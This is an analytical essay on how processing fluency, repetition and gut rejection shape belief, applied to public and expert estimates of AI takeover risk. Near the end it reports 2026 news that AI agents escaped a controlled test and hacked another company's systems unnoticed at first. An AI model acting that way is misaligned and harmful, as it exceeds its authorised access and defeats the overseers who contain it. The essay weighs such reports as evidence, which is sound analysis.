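Feedback lets a person measure how informative their rejections are. Suppose a doctor records her first reactions to reports of new treatments and finds that she rejected 90% of the treatments that later failed and 30% of those that later worked. The likelihood ratio for one of her rejections is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If she would otherwise give a treatment a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, her rejection lowers the odds to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. If she had rejected 90% of both kinds, the ratio would be 1 and her rejection wouldn't change the odds.

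Most people have no record of how often their gut rejections are right, partly because they seldom follow up claims they have dismissed. An editor who turns down a book may never learn whether it would have sold. Writing down quick verdicts and checking them later would provide the missing feedback, but only for claims that someone can settle within a reasonable time.

An explanation gives someone who rejects a claim on instinct something specific to test. If a physicist finds that an inventor's explanation of his perpetual motion machine leaves out half of the weights, she has a good reason to keep rejecting his claim. If an explanation removes the gut rejection, the claim may still be improbable, since a clear mechanism makes an event possible but not necessarily likely.

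When nobody is available to explain the claim, a premortem could help, though it is untested for this purpose. In this technique, described by Kahneman and Klein, members of a project team imagine that their plan has failed and take two minutes to write down why. It relies on evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. Someone who has rejected a claim could imagine learning that it was true and write down how that could be. Because imagining an outcome can also make it seem too likely, they should also imagine learning that the claim was false and write down why.

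### Judging truth on first reading

Researchers have tested several ways of making people rely less on ease of processing, nearly all with repeated statements. One of the most effective is to ask people to rate a statement's truth when they first see it. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect of repetition after such a rating averaged only 0.10, and its interval (−0.03 to 0.23) includes zero.

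In a second experiment by Bell and colleagues, 519 participants rated the truth of statements about invented products as they first read them. A few minutes later, they rated those statements not significantly truer than new ones (p = 0.175). Participants in the first experiment, who had only read the statements, showed the usual effect of rating repeated statements truer than new ones.

*An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) also found that early truth ratings removed the effect, but only when participants had relevant knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the result for invented products, which nobody could have known anything about.

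One explanation is that people store a "true" or "false" tag with each statement and sometimes retrieve it later. Bell and colleagues favour this account because participants who had rated the statements' truth at the start later gave slightly lower ratings to those labelled as advertising (p = 0.033). But the result was almost the same among participants who had only read the statements (p = 0.052), so the difference between the experiments is weak evidence for the account.

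People may also repeat their first answers. The average rating for old statements would then match the average for new ones, even if nobody had become better at telling true from false, and an early rating could preserve a mistaken gut rejection. The benefit of an early rating also seems temporary. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect of repetition returned after a week, and Ye and colleagues say the protection fades after about two days.

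### Warnings and corrections

General warnings have produced conflicting results. In three experiments reported in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) warned some participants before the exposure phase that they would see falsehoods. The effect of repetition was more than twice as large without the warning, and the warning still made a difference three to six days later.

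Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings across studies. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning before exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant after they controlled for other features. For warnings just before the test, the average was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without one.

The experiments by Jalbert and colleagues are better evidence about warnings before exposure than the meta-analysis, because they compared warned and unwarned participants directly. In the meta-analysis, only 204 of the 366 effects fall into the two groups for such warnings, and the researchers had to estimate the missing information for the rest. The experiments also suggest that a warning adds little when participants already have to rate truth at exposure.

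Warning people about the effect itself seems to help only if they pay attention. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the effect and asked them to prevent it. This made no significant difference in their first experiment. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that participants had understood, and the effect shrank but did not disappear.

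Telling people that a particular statement is false works better. When studies gave such cues during exposure, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones, with an average effect of −0.18 (interval −0.33 to −0.03). Without any cue, the average effect was 0.43. The table gives the published figures for different kinds of cue.

| Cue that a statement is false | Number of effects | Published figure | Effect if the figure is a change from 0.43 |
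|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed" | 5 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | 7 | −0.57 | −0.14 |
| Unreliable source | 16 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| Immediate feedback | 2 | −0.91 | −0.48 |
| Delayed feedback | 7 | −1.12 | −0.69 |

The last column is a reinterpretation of the published figures, which Ye and colleagues present as effect sizes. Read that way, their average, weighted by the number of effects, is −0.68, far from the overall −0.18. If they are instead changes from the effect without a cue, the average effect is −0.25, which fits much better. Either way, feedback seems to work better than labels, although there are few effects of each kind.

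Corrections can also fail over time. In experiments that Skurnik and colleagues reported in 2005, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false helped them in the short term but made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. Apparently the claim still felt familiar after they had forgotten the correction.

### Extra time, difficult print and self-knowledge

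If people who are rushed judge a claim by how easy it is to process, giving them more time should help. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) tested this in three experiments by giving half of the participants a very short deadline for answering "true" or "false". The percentages in the table combine both groups.

| Participants | Deadline | Repeated statements judged true | New statements judged true |
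|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.65 seconds | 61% | 51% |
| 149 | 1 second | 57% | 52% |
| 98 | 0.78 seconds on average | 59% | 48% |

Repetition had about the same effect with and without the deadline. The combined results were 16 times more probable if time pressure made no difference than if it increased the effect.

The last two experiments included easy statements, which most people could judge from what they knew. Participants with a deadline were as good at telling true statements from false ones as participants without one. People can therefore use their knowledge quickly, and the speed of a rejection is no reason to override it. However, participants heard each statement in full before the deadline began, so they may have started judging while they listened.

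Hard-to-read print also does not seem to make people reason better. A well-known 2007 experiment found that it helped people solve trick problems like the one about the bat and ball. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. They found that difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, but found no effect on how many problems people solved.

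Knowing about the influence of repetition may not help people notice it in themselves. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (2024), Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues asked participants to predict how much repetition would affect their own and other people's truth judgments. The first two experiments were inconclusive. In a larger third one, participants underestimated the effect, more for themselves than for others, and their predictions were unrelated to how much repetition affected them.

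People who try to correct for how easy a claim is to process can overcorrect. In the experiments by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, careful judgment reversed the effect of print contrast but not that of repetition. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no sign that participants who had been warned overcorrected for repetition, so the risk may depend on how readily people notice why a claim feels easy. With gut rejections, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a claim's strangeness as a reason to believe it.

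### Whether these remedies help new claims

Most of these remedies lower belief in repeated statements, which does not by itself help a claim someone is hearing for the first time. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) reports an online experiment in which warning participants that half of the statements were false lowered the credibility of repeated statements but left that of new ones unchanged.

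Reducing the influence of repetition doesn't always improve judgment. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* includes a model in which believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate when the source is credible, though it sometimes causes errors.

In two further experiments, Navarrete and colleagues placed little-known statements among others that were either obviously true or obviously false. Participants found the little-known statements, both new and repeated, more credible when the surrounding statements were obviously true. A strange claim may therefore seem less plausible when it appears next to absurd ones. But there is no sign that the surrounding statements made people's judgments more accurate.

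The third experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues included some statements that contradicted what participants had read earlier. For example, participants who had read that Isaac Newton discovered gravity later heard that Galileo did. Participants judged 46% of the contradictory statements true, not significantly different from the 48% for new statements. This gives no sign that reading a claim once biases people against a conflicting one. But there were few such statements, and the familiarity of the topic could have offset some loss of belief.

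General doubt could make people more likely to reject new claims. *Are you sure?* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) notes that uncertainty may encourage people to check information but may also lead them to mistrust true information. *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016) recommends making true information as easy to process as possible. That could help people accept an unfamiliar truth, but others can use the same method to spread falsehoods.

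To show that a remedy helps people judge new claims fairly, researchers would have to measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. Suppose people accept 30% of new true claims and 20% of new false ones. A remedy that raises these figures to 40% and 30% makes people more accepting but leaves the gap at 10 points. One that raises the first figure to 40% and leaves the second at 20% corrects some mistaken rejections without adding mistaken beliefs. None of these studies shows the second kind of improvement for claims people find absurd, so the four questions rest on reasoning about evidence and expertise, not on a direct test of whether asking them helps.

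## Does the research discredit gut rejection of AI takeover scenarios?

Some writers who take AI takeover seriously think other people dismiss it mainly because it sounds strange. Their case has four steps:

1. Many listeners find AI takeover unfamiliar and can't see what would cause it.
2. Both difficulties make a claim seem less true.
3. On this subject, neither difficulty is a good sign that the claim is false.
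4. A gut rejection of AI takeover therefore deserves little weight.

The conclusion concerns a feeling and leaves the probability of takeover open.

### Writers who argue this way

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, suggested that people judge an event improbable when it doesn't resemble what they think of as typical. His examples of events that seem absurd include an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward and machines thinking. The rule usually works, because most unsupported objects do fall, but it fails for a helium balloon. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, described three situations in which the rule misleads people:

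- They know an underlying law that should override appearances, as with the balloon.
- They have other abstract evidence, such as statistics, but go by appearances anyway.
- They apply today's idea of what is normal to a period long enough for it to change.

Long-range forecasts about AI mostly belong in the last group. But the feeling of absurdity is sometimes well founded, as with the unscrambled egg, which is almost impossible under the laws of physics. No known physical law rules out a thinking machine.

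Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, also argued from research on floods that people who have never lived through a global catastrophe may underrate the chance of one. People refused to buy flood insurance even when governments subsidised it heavily, and a 1962 study attributed this partly to their inability to imagine floods that had never happened. They seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. The comparison is imperfect because hydrologists can use records of smaller floods to estimate how often a very large one will occur, and nobody has such records for AI takeover.

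Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, starts by observing that when a company releases a new AI model such as GPT-4, people try it, find it impressive and become much more worried about AI. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, or if they have also learned something else, such as that experts are worried. But if they already expected a model this good, they should have taken that into account when deciding how worried to be before its release.

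An invented example shows why. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 1% chance. They also think it as likely as not that within five years they will see a system capable enough to raise their estimate to 10%. Their present estimate should be the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so it should be at least

0.5 × 10% = 5%

If they stay at 1%, they may be ignoring a future system because they can't yet picture it. Or the 10% may be too high, if they would be too easily impressed by a system in front of them. The calculation shows that the two numbers conflict, but not which one to change.

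In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander considers someone who hears about evolution and refuses to think further because they find it obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans. That person is making a mistake, but nobody has time to investigate every claim that sounds absurd. Alexander rejects the reply that we can rely on other people to correct us. One way to decide which absurd-sounding claims deserve a second look is to ask whether the rejection comes from knowledge or feedback, and whether it survives an explanation.

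### How familiar the claim is

Most people in the United States now know about AI, and many have thought about its dangers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 4% of adults had heard nothing about AI by early 2026, and 45% had heard a lot or a great deal. Polls by Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Politico (reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026) asked about threats to humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a third such poll, from before that summer's incidents with AI agents.

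| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% say AI is likely to make humanity extinct |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | 17% say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | 38% are very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% somewhat concerned |

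The results differ partly because people were asked different questions. Someone can be very concerned about a catastrophe they think has a 2% chance of happening. Many answers also seem to have little connection to what people would do. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who said extinction was likely considered other issues more important. Similarly, someone might rate a trivia statement as probably true but refuse to bet on it.

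Few Americans dismiss the danger completely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 11% were not concerned at all. In 2023, when the polling company YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, 10% called it impossible. By September 2026 the claim was also widely publicized. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

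These figures weaken the idea that most Americans find the claim unfamiliar, but they don't show how many can explain how a takeover might happen. Some answers suggest that explaining it is harder than recognizing the claim. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* ranks the two concerns in the same order. A criminal with a powerful tool is easier to picture than a tool with aims of its own, but people may also have good reasons to think human misuse more likely.

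Others reject a step in the argument for AI takeover. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 survey in which 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Someone who believes this has a reason, good or bad, to doubt an AI takeover, even if they have heard about it many times.

Even people who are familiar with AI through their work may not know the arguments for takeover scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that some goals help with almost any other aim. This idea is a central step in explaining how a takeover could happen.

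### Whether hearing the case changes people's estimates

If unfamiliarity makes people underrate AI takeover, becoming familiar with it should raise their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about a book that Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

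About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the averages below use each range's midpoint.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Gave the same answer | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
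|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The average answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median makes the event look more persuasive than it was, because it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

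The people who knew least changed their estimates most, as we would expect if unfamiliarity had been holding those estimates down. But they also had the most to learn, because an argument can give new evidence only to someone who hasn't already heard it. People with little earlier exposure did not start with significantly lower estimates than the others, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliarity lowers estimates. That may be because newcomers who found the idea absurd stayed away, having little reason to spend an evening on it.

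The survey had no comparison group, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. People's confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.30 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among those with only a little earlier exposure. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had genuinely revised their beliefs. It could equally be the effect seen in trivia experiments, where one earlier exposure made participants surer of their answers, whether or not those answers were right.

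A change to YouGov's 2023 poll gives a rough test of whether briefly mentioning the dangers of AI affects how concerned people are. In the first version, respondents read about a proposed pause in AI development and fears of "profound risks" before they said how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. YouGov then removed this material and made other wording changes, and the results were almost identical. Reading about the danger just beforehand therefore had no visible effect, although the different samples and other wording changes could have hidden one.

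Later YouGov results suggest that repetition can't be the only influence. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups must have come across the claim far more often by 2026, so if familiarity were enough to make it convincing, concern should have risen in both. The difference probably has more to do with whom people heard the claim from and what else they believe.

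None of these results isolates processing fluency. At Harvard, the audience received reasons, objections, a confident speaker and repetition at once. To separate these, researchers could have one group read the claim alone several times, a second read an explanation once and a third read about something else, then ask all three how probable the claim is. A higher estimate in the first group than in the third would show the effect of familiarity, and a still higher one in the second would show what an explanation adds.

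### How large the effect could be

Without a direct test, the trivia experiments can still give a rough idea of size. Suppose unfamiliarity has pushed a listener's estimate down by 0.37 standard deviations, Ye and colleagues' average for one repetition. Suppose also that a shift works equally at every level of plausibility, as the equal-shift model assumes. An estimate of 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations below the midpoint, so removing the effect gives

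Φ(−2.33 + 0.37) = Φ(−1.96) = 2.5%

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for a shift twice as large.

| Estimate now | After a shift of 0.37 | After a shift of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% | 46% |

Moving someone from 1% to 20% would take a shift of 1.48, four times the average effect of a repetition. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain part of a sceptic's doubt, but probably not most of the gap between a sceptic and someone who thinks takeover quite likely. The difference between 1% and 2.5% may still matter for policy, because a government that spent on precautions in proportion to the risk would spend two and a half times as much at the higher figure.

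The table is only an illustration, because the figure of 0.37 comes from truth ratings, mostly of trivia, and nobody has shown that a person's probability for a catastrophe shifts in the same way. It also leaves out the effect of lacking an explanation, so a good account of the mechanism could raise an estimate by more than the table shows.

### Sceptics who don't find the idea strange

Many people who doubt AI takeover have thought about it at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger examine each other's arguments in April and May 2023. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median chance of 20% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.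 The sceptics, mainly people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.12%.

Neither side moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of exposure to other views can't explain the disagreement, because the participants had been heavily exposed to them. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

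The sceptics did not think that powerful AI was a fantasy. Their median chance that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. They disagreed about other things:

- how long it will take AI to far exceed humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
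- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

None of these reasons depends on the claim sounding odd. For example, some sceptics thought an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do such damage. Someone could still hold that view after years of familiarity with the subject, and an engineer could investigate it.

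Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the sceptics gave 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

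The study is small, and its participants answered before AI agents became widely used. Their stated reasons may not be what originally led to their estimates, since people who reject something on instinct can find respectable reasons later. A good record in forecasting tournaments doesn't settle whether the estimates are right either, because those tournaments give feedback on events a few months or years away, and nobody has had feedback on forecasts for 2100. The study does show that people can keep very low estimates after weeks of close contact with the opposing case.

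Some gut rejections could be well founded because they respond to the type of argument being made. In a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one reader suggests that many machine learning researchers are cautious about drawing strong conclusions from abstract reasoning without directly relevant data. A researcher who has seen many elegant theories fail in experiments has had feedback on arguments of that kind, even though she has had none on AI takeover.

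Suppose that in her experience 1 in 20 such arguments turned out to be right. If she can find no flaw in a new one, she should start by giving it about a 5% chance of being right, however convincing it feels. A startling conclusion is no reason to go far below 5%, unless arguments with startling conclusions were right less often than the rest.

Finding a claim hard to process is therefore weaker evidence that it is false when the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity than when it comes from failing to find a mechanism, at least among people who know enough about AI to have found one if it existed.

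### People who discuss takeover every day

The research also applies to people who find AI takeover convincing. Those who work on the problem hear the claim constantly, mostly from colleagues who read the same essays and cite each other. The technical terms and explanations become easy to process. They also imagine detailed scenarios, which can make an outcome seem more probable without any new evidence. If newcomers should distrust their feeling that takeover is absurd, people who work on the problem should also distrust their feeling that it is obvious.

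People who have often heard that AI could take over may have more reason to correct their gut judgment than people who find the claim new, because repetition seems to raise belief in repeated statements more than it lowers belief in new ones. In the text-message study by Fazio and colleagues, going from 1 exposure to 16 raised ratings by about one point. If the same curve continued, which nobody has tested, going from 16 to 256 would add another point. A person who works on AI risk could pass 256 exposures within a few months.

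An example shows how much this objection could matter. If we move a newcomer's estimate of 1% and a committed believer's estimate of 20% towards each other by 0.37 standard deviations each, they become 2.5% and 11%. If the believer's correction should be twice as large because the believer has heard the claim so often, 20% becomes 5.7%. Doubling the newcomer's correction as well would bring both estimates to just under 6%. These figures have the same weaknesses as the earlier calculation, but anyone who uses that calculation against the sceptic has to accept this one too.

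Surveys find more concern among people who know more about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a YouGov survey from late 2024 in which 36% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Repetition could produce this pattern, and so could worried people reading more about what worries them, though people who want to reduce AI risk often cite such results as a sign that knowledge leads to concern.

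The other evidence is mixed. At Harvard, people with more prior exposure did not start with higher estimates, and the self-described experts were the only group in which nobody's estimate rose. The forecasters who spent weeks reading opposing arguments hardly changed their estimates, although a strong repetition effect should have shifted them. Familiarity alone may therefore affect judgments of contested claims less than judgments of trivia, in which case both corrections should be smaller.

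Believers can reply that they have heard the objections as often as the claim, and that they gained real understanding along with familiarity. This is surely true of some of them. One check is whether a person can name the argument or observation that changed their mind and explain why it should persuade someone new to the subject. If they remember only that the idea gradually stopped sounding strange, they are describing an effect that repetition alone can produce.

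Sceptics also have familiar phrases, such as "it's only a tool" and "we can always unplug it". These are short and easy to picture, and people have heard them for decades. Repetition may have made these reassurances more convincing.

### Why discounting a rejection is not a reason to believe

If a listener rejects AI takeover only because it sounds strange, the argument is right that this feeling deserves little weight. Suppose the other evidence gives takeover a 3% chance, and the listener has treated their feeling of absurdity as further evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowered their estimate to about 1%. If they decide that the feeling carries no information, they should return to 3% but go no higher.

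If discounting a gut rejection counted as support for the rejected claim, it would also support absurd claims. The claim that dolphins are planning to seize the world's ports is unfamiliar too, and most people would reject it before working out a reason. Some of that reaction may be surprise, but the claim is just as improbable once the surprise is removed, because dolphins can't operate a port.

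Yudkowsky warned against this kind of misuse. His 2008 chapter ends by advising readers to address an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing a psychological one. If there are no factual errors, he asks, why should the psychology matter? A little knowledge of psychology, he says, tempts people to intervene in arguments where they lack the technical knowledge to judge the question. Someone who answers every doubt about AI takeover by citing the absurdity heuristic makes this mistake.

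A listener with no relevant knowledge could try relying on people who have studied the question. But the forecasters' medians of 20% and 0.12% show how little this settles. Their ordinary average is about 10%. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, another common way to combine forecasts, gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, or about 1.7%

The two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of six. Both estimates are well above the probability most people have in mind when they call something absurd, and well below 50%.

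### Separating evidence from repetition in the 2026 news

The news of 2026 has both made AI takeover more familiar and provided new evidence about AI systems. As The Straits Times reported, OpenAI revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. Readers saw these facts repeatedly, often together in the same article.

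To separate the two influences, a reader can count events instead of reports and ask what each item adds.

| What the reader sees | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A first reliable report that agents hacked a company | Evidence about what such systems do |
| Another article retelling the same hack | Almost nothing, once the reader trusts the first report |
| An investigation with new details of how the agents behaved | Evidence, to the extent that the details are new |
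| A researcher's warning | Some evidence if the researcher knows something the reader doesn't, and less if they are reacting to the same event |
| A poll showing that the public is worried | Very little, since the respondents have seen the same news |

Suppose a reader starts with a 1% estimate that AI will eventually take over, and thinks such a hack is three times as likely if it will as if it won't. The hack raises their estimate to about 2.9%. Ten more articles about the same hack shouldn't change the estimate. But if the reader lets each one multiply the odds by 1.2, because the danger feels a little more real each time, the estimate climbs to about 16%, with nearly all of the increase coming from repetition.

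The factor of three is debatable. A concerned reader may point out that the agents did something nobody had authorised and that their developer did not notice at first. A sceptical reader may answer that people did find out, and that breaking into a company is far from controlling human affairs, so the ratio could be close to 1. Neither argument depends on how strange the idea of takeover sounds.

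What the reader expected also matters. Someone who predicted in 2025 that AI agents would soon break out of a test has already taken most of this evidence into account, as Carlsmith's argument implies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the best questions the two sides could find was whether testers would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself without human help, before 2030. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Both groups thought one such discovery should change their minds a little, so a reader whose estimate has jumped after a single incident has reason to check whether the incident or the coverage caused the jump.

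To help with that check, a reader who has just learned of an incident can write down their new estimate and the facts that justify it, then make a fresh estimate from the same facts a month later. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, only about a fifth of the effect of one exposure remained by then. The same facts should justify the same estimate, so if the second is much lower, the vividness of the news probably inflated the first. This works less well if the story stays in the news all month.
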